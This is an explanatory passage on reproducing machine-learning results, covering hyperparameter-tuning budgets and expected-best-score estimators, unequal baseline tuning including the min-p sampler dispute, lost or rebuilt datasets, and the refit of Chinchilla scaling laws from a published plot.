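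One experiment compared two programs that sort film-review sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. The first was a neural network and the second was logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. After 50 trials, the network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, but its expected best after 16 trials was 39.5%. A reproducer who ran 16 trials and got 39.5% would therefore have done exactly as well as expected, despite being a point below the 50-trial result. Logistic regression was ahead for up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that, so two careful teams running different numbers of trials could disagree about which was better.

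The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much tuning a published score took. For BiDAF, a question-answering system, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one GPU, before the expected best score reached the published one. The original authors had not reported their tuning budget. The estimate depends on the search space, which Dodge and colleagues had to choose themselves.

To calculate the curve, sort the scores of the B completed trials from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If one draws at random from these scores, the chance of getting v_j or less is j/B. The chance that the best of n draws is v_j or less is (j/B)^n. The expected best score is therefore

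V = Σ v_j × [(j/B)^n − ((j − 1)/B)^n]

If five trials scored 70, 74, 78, 80 and 81, the expected best score from two trials is 78.84, using weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25 respectively.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It allows the same trial to come up twice, as it does in 5 of the 25 possible pairs in the example, and drawing 70 twice gives no second chance at a better score. Their unbiased version counts only combinations of different trials:

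U = Σ v_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The five scores form ten pairs. The best score is 74 in one pair, 78 in two, 80 in three and 81 in four, so the expected best of two rises to 79.4. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, with 25 trials per method, the bias reversed the average ranking of two text classifiers.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that their estimator was biased but still recommended it because the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. They ran 100 trials for each of two classifiers, repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials, and found that the unbiased estimate ranked the worse classifier first more often than the biased one did. They tested the case where n equals the number of trials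 in the sample, which makes the unbiased estimate the highest score, so a single lucky trial can decide the comparison. A reproducer who publishes every trial's score lets readers calculate either version.

The choice of formula usually matters less than the small number of trials. Lourie and colleagues drew two samples of 25 trials from the same data on two text classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler MLP. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 13 or 20 trials in one sample, depending on the formula, but never overtook it in the other.

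The usual way to put a margin of error on an estimate of the expected best score is bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate from many random resamples of the trials. It works badly here because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one already seen. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials, 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true expected best score only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

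Lourie and colleagues found a method that works. They use the completed trials to calculate upper and lower limits for F(y), the probability that one trial scores y or less. The best of n trials scores y or less with probability F(y)^n, so raising both limits to the power n gives limits for the best score. The resulting band contains the whole curve of median best scores with the stated probability. But limiting the first k points of the curve from above at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so fifty trials cover a budget of up to eight, and ten trials give a useful upper limit only for a budget of one. In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues got much narrower bands from 48 trials by assuming the bowl-shaped loss described above.

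All these curves also depend on the search space. A method will look easy to tune if the reproducer searches only a small region around settings that already work.

### A reproduction that took 980 GPU-hours

Finding settings that a paper leaves out can use up a large part of a reproducer's budget. Ashok and Aekula (2022), in *[Re] Does Self-Supervision Always Improve Few-Shot Learning?*, reproduced *When Does Self-supervision Improve Few-shot Learning?* (2020), a paper about recognising new categories from a few labelled images. The original paper proposed training the program at the same time on puzzles that need no labels, such as working out how the pieces of an image were shuffled. It claimed that these puzzles improve accuracy on the main task.

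After Ashok and Aekula fixed errors in the released code, their numbers still did not match. The team's blog post, DAGsHub's *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2021*, attributes this to the hyperparameters. It says the original authors used different settings for each result and gave them in neither the paper nor its appendix, so the team had to run a search for every setup. In the formal report, the team does not repeat this complaint and even praises the paper's clear descriptions of its experiments, "including the hyperparameters". Perhaps the paper gave only some of the settings.

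The report gives 980 GPU-hours as the total for the project, although the blog post gives the impression that the searches alone took that long. About 700 of those hours went to 250 other experiments, which leaves about 280 hours for 24 searches, or roughly 12 hours each.

The 24 searches covered three datasets, two networks and four versions of the method, including the baseline without puzzles. Each search tuned the learning rate and the handling of batch normalisation (a way of rescaling values inside the network). For the versions with puzzles, it also tuned the weight given to them. The team chose the settings with the highest validation accuracy and reused them on similar datasets to save compute.

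The team probably made a mistake in drawing the learning rate uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.03. Only 3% of draws fell below 0.001, whereas a log-uniform draw would have put about 40% there. At the speeds in the report, one full-length training run took between 3 and 15 hours, so the 12-hour search must have used very few trials or much shorter runs.

On the original network, the results were still close to the published ones:

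| Dataset | Original, without → with jigsaw puzzle | Reproduction, without → with jigsaw puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87.3% → 89.8% | 87.09% → 89.57% |
| Cars | 91.7% → 92.4% | 91.00% → 92.67% |
| Aircraft | 91.4% → 91.8% | 91.90% → 91.72% |
| Dogs | 83.0% → 85.7% | 83.52% → 86.10% |
| Flowers | 89.2% → 92.2% | 89.92% → 90.98% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 75.2% → 76.2% | 74.07% → 77.29% |

The puzzle helped on five of the six datasets. The exception was aircraft, where the original gain was small and the reproduced difference was well within the margin of error. Aircraft was also one of the datasets run with settings from another dataset, so a separate search might have changed the result. The puzzle lowered accuracy on all five of the smaller datasets when used with a smaller network and lower-resolution images, a setup not tested in the original paper.

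Fostiropoulos and colleagues examined 142 replication reports from the journal ReScience C. They counted 81% of the replications as successful, 9% as partly successful and 10% as failures. Papers whose replications failed lacked hyperparameter details 19.9% more often than papers whose replications succeeded, and lacked code 15.8% more often. These differences are uncertain because only 14 replications failed. They also don't show that missing settings caused the failures, since authors who leave out settings may be careless in other ways.

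For 71 of the 142 original papers, the hyperparameters were scattered across sources such as the text, the code and default values. Reproducers who pieced them together from the text failed at a higher rate than those who took them from the code. The configuration files and default values in any released code are therefore worth checking before running a search.

### Tuning towards the published number

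When the first results come out low, adjusting the settings until the published number appears will often succeed even if that number is wrong.

If method A averages 83.3%, not the published 84.3%, a reproducer can still match the published figure by training repeatedly. Say a match is anything within half a point of that figure, and accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about half a point. A single run will then match about 16% of the time. A reproducer who trains up to 20 times and stops at the first match will get one with probability 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%, so the match is hardly any evidence that the published number is right. Changing the hyperparameters as well gives the reproducer more ways to reach the published figure.

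The reproducer should choose settings by their validation scores, never by how close they come to the published result, and should fix the number of trials in advance. Random search can stop at any time, but the reproducer should stop early because the money has run out, not because a trial has matched the published result. If the planned search falls short of that result, the report should say so. The reproducer can still extend the search, as long as the report gives the outcomes of both the planned and extended searches and the total number of trials.

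Hiding the target result removes the temptation. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), AI agents have to replicate a figure without seeing the original plot. A human has usually read the paper already, and has to rely on a written plan instead.

Ashok and Aekula began their searches because their results did not match the paper's, so they could easily have ended up tuning towards the published numbers. They instead picked the best settings in each search by validation accuracy, so the final results could still differ from the paper's, and on aircraft they did. They also searched for the baseline's settings, since tuning only the method with puzzles could have been enough to give it a lead.

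Looking for settings that give the published number can still be useful. If one setting out of 200 gives 84.3%, the authors may have used something similar. The reproducer can ask them, or train with that setting under new seeds to see whether the score stays close to 84.3%.

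## Tuning the baselines as hard as the new method

A results table can be accurate and still unfair if the authors compare the best of many trials of their new method with the best of a few trials of the baseline. Rerunning the released code won't reveal this, because the code uses the settings the authors picked for each method.

Suppose that methods A and B in the bird paper are equally good, and that for both, the accuracy of a randomly drawn setting follows a bell curve with a mean of 82.25% and a standard deviation of one point. The best of 30 trials will then score 84.3% on average, and the best of 3 will score 83.1%. Those are the two figures in the paper's table, so A's whole lead could come from having ten times as many tuning trials.

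| Trials for A | Trials for B | A's average lead | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 1.2 points | 91% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 points | 75% |
| 30 | 30 | None | 50% |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If the methods are identical, each of the 33 trials in the first row is equally likely to be the best, and 30 of them belong to A, so A has a 30 in 33 chance of having the best one. Training again with fresh seeds doesn't help, because A's chosen setting really is better than B's. The reproducer has to search for B's settings as hard as the authors searched for A's.

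Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method can take less compute than a full reproduction. If the paper reports 30 tuning trials for the new method, the reproducer can run that method once at its published settings, to check that their setup agrees with the paper's, and use the rest of the compute budget for 30 trials of the baseline. If the paper omits the number of trials, as most do, the reproducer may have to tune both methods.

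### Recommenders and architecture search

In 2019, researchers found many weak baselines in work on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, tested matrix factorisation, a simple method that describes each user and film by a short list of numbers. They used MovieLens 10M, a collection of ten million film ratings on which papers had been reporting improvements for years. When carefully set up, matrix factorisation beat the published results of all the newer methods.

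In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Papers on architecture search, in which a program designs the neural network, compared elaborate search methods with one another, but seldom with picking designs at random from the same space. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, made this comparison using a version of random search that shares trained parameters between designs. It matched or beat the leading search methods on a language-modelling benchmark and came close to them on an image benchmark. Much of the performance credited to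 the search methods therefore probably came from the space of designs, which people had chosen.

The problem persists. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested five recent neural models designed to infer what a user currently wants. They ran each model's released code with the best settings reported in its paper and compared the models with several traditional, non-neural recommenders. Two of the five did not reach their published results, and at least one traditional method consistently beat each of the five.

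When a new model falls short of its published score, a reproducer should compare the tuned baseline with both the published score and the reproduced one. If the baseline beats both, the conclusion that it outperforms the new model doesn't depend on the failed reproduction. If it beats only the reproduced score, a bug or a wrong setting in the reproduction could explain the baseline's lead.

### What min-p sampling does

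A well-documented recent dispute over tuning concerns samplers, the rules for picking a language model's next token. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, which the temperature, τ, then adjusts. Values of τ above 1 make the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens come up more often and the text becomes more varied but less coherent.

Basic sampling draws from the full list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token v whose probability is high enough relative to that of the most probable token:

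P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

Suppose the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with p_base = 0.1 sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. When the probabilities are spread more evenly, p_max is lower, so the threshold falls and min-p keeps more tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025. Among its evidence were these accuracies for Mistral 7B, a small language model, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K:

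| Sampler | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 29.56% | 17.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top-p | 36.09% | 27.67% | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Min-p | 35.18% | 30.86% | 18.42% | 6.21% |

Min-p leads at any fixed temperature from 1.0 upwards. But all three samplers do best at 0.7, where top-p leads by 0.9 points, less than the standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Someone who can choose the temperature therefore has no reason to prefer min-p for these problems. Much of the later argument is about whether to treat temperature as a fixed condition of the comparison or as another hyperparameter to tune.

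### Comparing samplers at equal numbers of settings

The dispute began with a Stanford PhD student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. According to Schaeffer (2025), in the blog version of *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the student came to feel that all samplers were roughly the same and that selective presentation could make any of them the winner. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the full paper, then tested this on GSM8K with a very large sweep:

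- 9 models, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.
- 4 samplers: basic, top-k, top-p and min-p.
- 31 temperatures, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1.
- 6 values each of k, p and p_base, mostly taken from the original paper. Basic sampling has only its temperature to set.
- 3 seeds.

All the combinations add up to about 31,800 runs. This sweep and a second one took about 6,000 A100-hours, or roughly $3,800 at the rates Salunkhe and colleagues used for RECLAIM.

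Schaeffer and colleagues first averaged each setting's score over the three seeds. They then estimated each sampler's expected best score from N random settings, for every N from 1 to 100, by averaging over 150 random draws. Comparing the curves at the same N gives every sampler the same tuning budget. Schaeffer reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and that top-p did better on the other three.

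A second analysis, again with N settings per sampler, subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score. Min-p matched or trailed the other samplers. The separate curves are better evidence, because this comparison puts min-p at a disadvantage. The three other samplers had 3N settings between them, so min-p would come first only a quarter of the time even if all four samplers were identical.

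The original authors objected that the sweep had used the wrong prompt format. Schaeffer and colleagues had run every model with a command copied from the original authors' public notebook, and that command formatted the questions for Llama models. The original authors clarified that other models needed the standard format. A rerun with that format gave nearly identical results, except that min-p now scored higher on 2 of 12 models, which Schaeffer identifies as the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The objection was reasonable, and checking it also tested whether the first result depended on the prompt.

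Someone with one GPU could run a smaller version. Nguyen and colleagues report that one evaluation of Mistral 7B took 2 to 5 minutes with min-p, top-p or top-k. Twenty random settings for each of the four samplers would take less than seven hours on an A100. That would test the claim for one model but miss the two Gemma exceptions.

### Who got more tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the settings the original authors had tried, and found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as basic sampling. These ratios come from a different experiment, AlpacaEval Creative Writing, in which a language model judges each sampler's text against text from basic sampling at temperature 1, and a score of 50% means a tie. The ratios can't explain the GSM8K results, in which the choice of temperature matters more.

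The full AlpacaEval results, in the appendix of the revised min-p paper, show how the extra trials may have helped min-p. Leaving aside repeats and runs in which the temperature varied, they include 13 combinations of temperature and p_base for min-p, 9 combinations for top-p and 2 temperatures for basic sampling. Min-p's best win rate was 56.54%, but a repeat of the same setting, labelled with another seed, scored 52.86%. The two results are consistent, since each has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, but the higher one appears in the main text. In the same comparison, basic sampling at that temperature scored 53.18%.

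The other complaint about this experiment concerns which scores the original paper reported. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, at temperature 1, it gave the higher of two available scores for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p. (The critique attributes min-p's lower score to p_base = 0.01, but the appendix lists it under 0.1.) Both choices favoured min-p, but all four scores are well within the margin of error of one another.

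### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and kept 54 valid responses. They generated the stories at three temperatures and two diversity settings. The first version of the paper reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was statistically significant.

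That result came from a single test that pooled all the settings. In the low-diversity setting, top-p had p = 0.1, which leaves the model very few tokens to choose from, and its stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity. This baseline was also badly tuned, and pooling let it lower top-p's average. The paper at first left out the ratings for basic sampling, a third of those collected, and added them after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the omission.

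Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the high-diversity setting, which the original authors had told them to focus on. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with two baselines at three temperatures on two ratings. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five. With 12 tests, a few may be significant by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it from 0.05 to about 0.004. Min-p then remained significantly better in only one test, against basic sampling on quality at temperature 3.

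This is good evidence against "consistently", but weak evidence that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the highest average in all 12 comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction often misses small real differences. But the 12 comparisons are not independent, because the same people rated the same few stories. Each configuration was represented by only three stories, so more raters could not have shown whether further min-p stories would be as good.

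Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with longer stories, a new rubric and better-chosen settings for top-p (0.9 and 0.95 instead of 0.1 and 0.9). This time the software applied the temperature before it cut the list of tokens. In the first study it did so afterwards, which may be why top-p performed fairly well at temperature 3. Nguyen and colleagues write that the second study reinforced their findings, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere, so a user who wanted the best stories would gain nothing from it.

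### What the authors replied, and what remains open

Nguyen and colleagues answer several of the criticisms in the revised version of their paper. They withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that over 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures because users often pick a temperature first. They chose p = 0.9 and 0.95 for top-p because model providers commonly recommend such values and independent studies had found them best.

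They also report an experiment with equal tuning, in which they tried 20 settings each for min-p and top-p on GSM8K. Mistral 7B answered each question several times, and the majority answer counted. They measured accuracy and the diversity of the correct answers, and min-p generally gave the better combination. The large sweep doesn't contradict this, since it measured only accuracy. People raise the temperature to get more varied text, so a sampler could be useful even if it doesn't improve the best accuracy on maths problems.

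Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that all the samplers seem to perform about equally after equal tuning, but that more research would be needed to be sure. They add that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where every sampler does worse. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) goes further and calls min-p's apparent advantage an artifact of unequal tuning. The sweep largely supports this claim for the best achievable score on GSM8K, but the claim has not been shown to hold for performance at a fixed high temperature.

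Settling that second question would require tuning top-p at the high temperature itself. In the AlpacaEval results at temperature 1.5, top-p won 0% of comparisons with p = 0.98, 1% with 0.95, 2% with 0.9 and 24% with 0.8. Its score was still rising at the lowest value tried, so the range was too narrow. The critics' sweep went down only to 0.7. A later paper on another sampler, p-less, suggests that lower values are worth trying. Schaeffer points out that in the paper's wider search, top-p with p = 0.4 nearly matched p-less on GSM8K over temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Top-p scored 0.264 and p-less 0.267 on a measure that combines accuracy across that range.

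The critique fared worse with reviewers than the original paper. Schaeffer writes that conferences rejected it several times and that ICML 2026 referred it for an ethics review, partly because of its accusatory framing. The ML Reproducibility Challenge later gave it one of two Outstanding Paper Awards for 2026.

### When equal trial counts are unfair

Methods differ in how many tuning trials they need, so giving each the same small number tends to favour the simpler method. Basic sampling has one hyperparameter, temperature, and 31 trials cover every value in the critics' sweep. Min-p has 186 combinations on the same grid, so 31 trials cover only a sixth of them. One remedy is to plot each method's expected best score against the number of trials and keep adding trials until the curves flatten. If money runs out first, the result holds only for the number of trials run.

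Trials may also differ in how long they take. Nguyen and colleagues found that two other samplers, eta and epsilon, took about two hours each on GSM8K, against at most five minutes for min-p or top-p. Twenty trials of eta would therefore take about 40 hours, and twenty of min-p less than two. Giving each method the same number of trials suits a claim about the best score a method can reach, while giving each the same computing time suits a claim about which method a user with limited computing time should pick. If the two comparisons favor different methods, a reproducer should report both.

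A default such as p = 0.9 comes from years of other people's tuning, which nobody counts in the budget, so the baseline may start with an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues defend their top-p settings on this basis, which is reasonable at ordinary temperatures. But the usual default may be a poor choice at temperature 2 or 3, far above where most people use top-p.

A new method can also be valuable because it needs no tuning. P-less has no threshold to set, so it would be useful even if it only matched top-p with a threshold found by search. Schaeffer accepts that a tuning-free sampler that works well at high temperatures would be useful, and objects mainly to the claim that p-less consistently outperforms the alternatives. A reproducer can test for this benefit by comparing both methods at their defaults and again after tuning. If the new method leads only at the defaults, the result supports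 the claim that it is easier to use, but not that it is more accurate.

Giving each search the same number of trials doesn't make the search ranges equal either. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) compares the gains from tuning a new hyperparameter, β, with those from tuning top-p or temperature, using simulated searches of up to 15 draws. Its grid has six values of β, from 1/4 to 8, but only four of p and three of temperature, from 0.6 to 1.0, so a search over β can reach more extreme settings than a search over temperature. The paper also describes drawing up to 15 distinct values of one hyperparameter, but the grid has at most six for any of them.

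With a very small budget, tuning the baseline can weaken a claim more easily than it can confirm one. If the baseline reaches the new method's published score within five trials, and does so again with fresh seeds, the reported lead is gone, although more tuning might improve the new method too. If the baseline is still behind after five trials and the new method had 30, the reproducer has learned little about which method is better.

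## When the dataset cannot be rebuilt

If a paper omits the learning rate, a reproducer can search for one that works, but missing data can't be recovered this way. Occasionally the whole dataset is gone, but more often part of it remains, and the reproducer has to decide whether that part can still be used to test the claim.

### How data go missing

Some data never become public. Health data, for example, are hard to release without a risk that someone will identify the patients. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) reviewed over 300 papers and found that about 51% of the health papers used public datasets, compared with more than 90% of those in computer vision and in language processing.

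Publishers also withdraw datasets. Stable Diffusion and other image generators were trained partly on LAION-5B, a list of five billion image links with captions. The dataset's developers took it down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 they released Re-LAION-5B, which omits the links to the detected material (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). Using an old copy of the original does not solve the problem, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries.

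LAION-5B was shrinking even before that. It holds links rather than images, so each user has to download the images from the original websites. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the links it tried were dead. Hong and colleagues measured the loss in DataComp CommonPool, a similar collection released in April 2023, whose curators had downloaded every image beforehand. In April 2025 they tried a random sample of 12.8 million links, and 21.4% failed, or about 11% a year if the rate was steady. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a later crawl of 372 million DataComp links, in which 24% failed. Only about 40% of the links gave a usable image, mostly because the study rejected small images.

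A dataset published as a list of social-media posts cannot be fully rebuilt once some of the posts have been deleted. Before choosing a target result, a reproducer can test 1,000 random links, which is enough to estimate the share that no longer work to within about three percentage points.

A working link may also lead to a different image than it originally did. CommonPool's table includes a hash of each image (a short code computed from its contents), so a reproducer can check for this. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that an attacker could plant harmful training images at old addresses, and the same check guards against that.

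Licences and access rules can prevent people from obtaining data that still exist. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) mentions that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, has restricted access to its openly licensed images, and that more and more websites block crawlers. Of the CommonPool links that failed, 19% failed because the downloader lacked permission.

In other cases the raw data are available but the filtering or split is not. If the bird researchers discarded blurry photographs and split the rest at random, nobody else can tell which 5,000 they tested on. *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Hille, Stubbemann and Hanika, 2024) suggests quickly checking whether the number of examples left after preprocessing matches the paper's.

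Hosted language models disappear too. Many recent papers use a commercial model to write training examples or to grade answers, as the AlpacaEval test in the min-p dispute did. Once the company retires that version of the model, outsiders can't reproduce the examples or grades.

### Asking the authors

The easiest remedy is to email the authors, though this often fails. A team at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to reproduce five "zero-interaction" security schemes, which let devices in the same room or car recognise one another from sensor data such as background noise. None of the five papers had published code or data. According to the team's article *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019), one group of authors sent its code and another sent its data. The rest either did not reply or refused, citing intellectual property and privacy.

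The Darmstadt team ran the data they did receive through Weka, the program the authors had used, but could not reproduce the published results, probably because Weka's default settings had changed between versions.

Authors who can't share private data may still agree to send the list of items in each split or their model's answer to each test item, or to run the reproducer's code on the data themselves. Running the code this way tests the method almost as well as having the data, but the reproducer can't look for wrong labels or for test items that leaked into the training set.

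### Using the part that survives

Losing training data usually makes every method somewhat worse. Losing test data changes the measurement itself, and the score can go up.

Suppose the bird paper's 5,000 test photographs came as links, and 1,000 of the links are now dead. Most of the hard photographs were on hobbyists' websites, many of which have closed, while the easy ones were on large sites that are still running.

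| Photographs | Original number | Still available | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,000 | 3,600 | 91% | 90% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 400 | 57.5% | 55.5% |

On the full set, A gets 3,640 easy and 575 hard photographs right, which gives the published 84.3%. On the surviving 4,000, it gets 3,276 and 230 right, or 87.65%. The same method scores more than three points higher because the test has become easier.

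B's score also rises, from 83.1% to 86.55%. Someone who ran only A and compared it with B's published score would find a lead of 4.55 points instead of 1.2. Someone who ran only B would conclude that the baseline beats A's published 84.3%. Running both on the surviving photographs gives A a lead of 1.1 points, close to the original. This makes the comparison fair, but A's new score of 87.65% still can't show whether the published 84.3% was right.

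The repaired comparison also applies only to the surviving photographs. If all of A's 60 extra correct answers were on hard photographs, its lead over B would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.6. A claim that a method helps with difficult cases may therefore be untestable on the photographs that remain.

The reproducer can get back to the absolute number in two ways. If the authors released their model's answer to each photograph, the reproducer can score those answers on the surviving 4,000 and compare both models on the same photographs. Otherwise, the reproducer can weight each group's accuracy by its original share of the dataset, which here gives 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 57.5% = 84.3%. Weighting works only if the reproducer knows which group each lost photograph belonged to, and if the surviving hard photographs are typical of the lost ones. The first condition is often easy to meet, because a file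 of dead links usually still contains the labels or captions.

Replacing missing items with new ones restores the dataset's size but not necessarily its mix of content. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset that consists of links. Whenever a link failed permanently, the software took another from the 1.7 million remaining. The replacements can only come from websites that still work, so whatever the dead sites specialised in stays under-represented. The maintainers of Public Domain 12M instead replace a missing image with one that resembles it in content and quality, and they store their own copies so that few images go missing.

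### Rebuilding the data from the published recipe

If too little survives, a reproducer can collect new data by following the paper's description. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, provide the best evidence on how close such a rebuild can get. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was not lost. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers had spent so many years testing on the same images that their models had become too closely fitted to them, so they made a new test set as much like the old one as possible:

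1. They gathered candidate images from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period.
2. They showed each candidate to at least ten paid online workers, with the original instructions, and asked them to pick out the images that showed a named object. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency.
3. For each of 1,000 categories, they drew ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.
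4. They checked the result by hand and removed wrong labels.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed:

| Model | Original test set | Rebuilt test set | Rank, original → rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

With 10,000 images, chance can shift accuracy by about one point in either direction. Overfitting to the old test set is also an unlikely cause. It would have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, a one-point lead on the old set grew to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points, and the better models again lost less.

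The most likely cause was how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets with higher selection frequencies from the same pool of candidates, and the average change in accuracy went from −11.8 points to −3.2 and +2.1. All three sets were correctly labelled, but average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which was used, about as much as the whole range among the neural networks developed after AlexNet.

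*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Flickr candidates are on average less recognisable than ImageNet images, which had already been screened. A candidate that nine of the ten workers picked is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have been overrated by chance, so the rebuilt set is harder than its scores indicate.

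In a simplified model of this effect, the rebuilt set is a mixture of images like the originals and images like the unselected pool. The pool's share is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With α = β = 2, the pool's share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Weighting surviving data by difficulty, as in the bird example, can be biased in the same way if the measure of difficulty is noisy.

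A rebuilt test set can support a claim that one method beats another, but a score ten points below the published one is weak evidence against the published number. Models with known scores on the original data can help calibrate the rebuilt set. Across the ImageNet models, accuracy on the rebuilt set was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, which predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, close to the 67.0% it got. If a method scores well below the line fitted to the other models, the difficulty of the rebuilt set probably isn't the reason.

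### Recovering values from a figure

If the missing data are experimental results, researchers may be able to recover them from a published plot. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chinchilla Scaling* to check an analysis whose training runs few outsiders could have afforded to repeat.

The original paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger language model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate. The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from their own model, Chinchilla. They reached this conclusion in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the final loss of each model:

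L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

Hoffmann and colleagues had published a scatter plot of these runs, but no table. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the plot to SVG, a format that stores the position and colour of every point as text. The positions gave each model's size and training compute, and the colours gave its loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01, and the axis for model size had no tick marks, so they had to assume that each label was centred on its value. They recovered 245 points, set aside five outliers with very little training text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

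| | Published fit | Fit to recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

The published fit matched the recovered points poorly and contradicted the original paper's advice. Its confidence interval for β/(α + β), which determines how fast the ideal model size grows with compute, was also far too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide, and estimated that one as narrow as the published interval would have required some 600,000 training runs.

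Hoffmann's team confirmed the main cause. To fit the formula, their software adjusted the five constants until the error stopped improving noticeably. They had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. It also stopped too early when calculating the confidence interval. Rounding added to the problem. The paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files gave 0.2849, a difference that changes the last term of the formula by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

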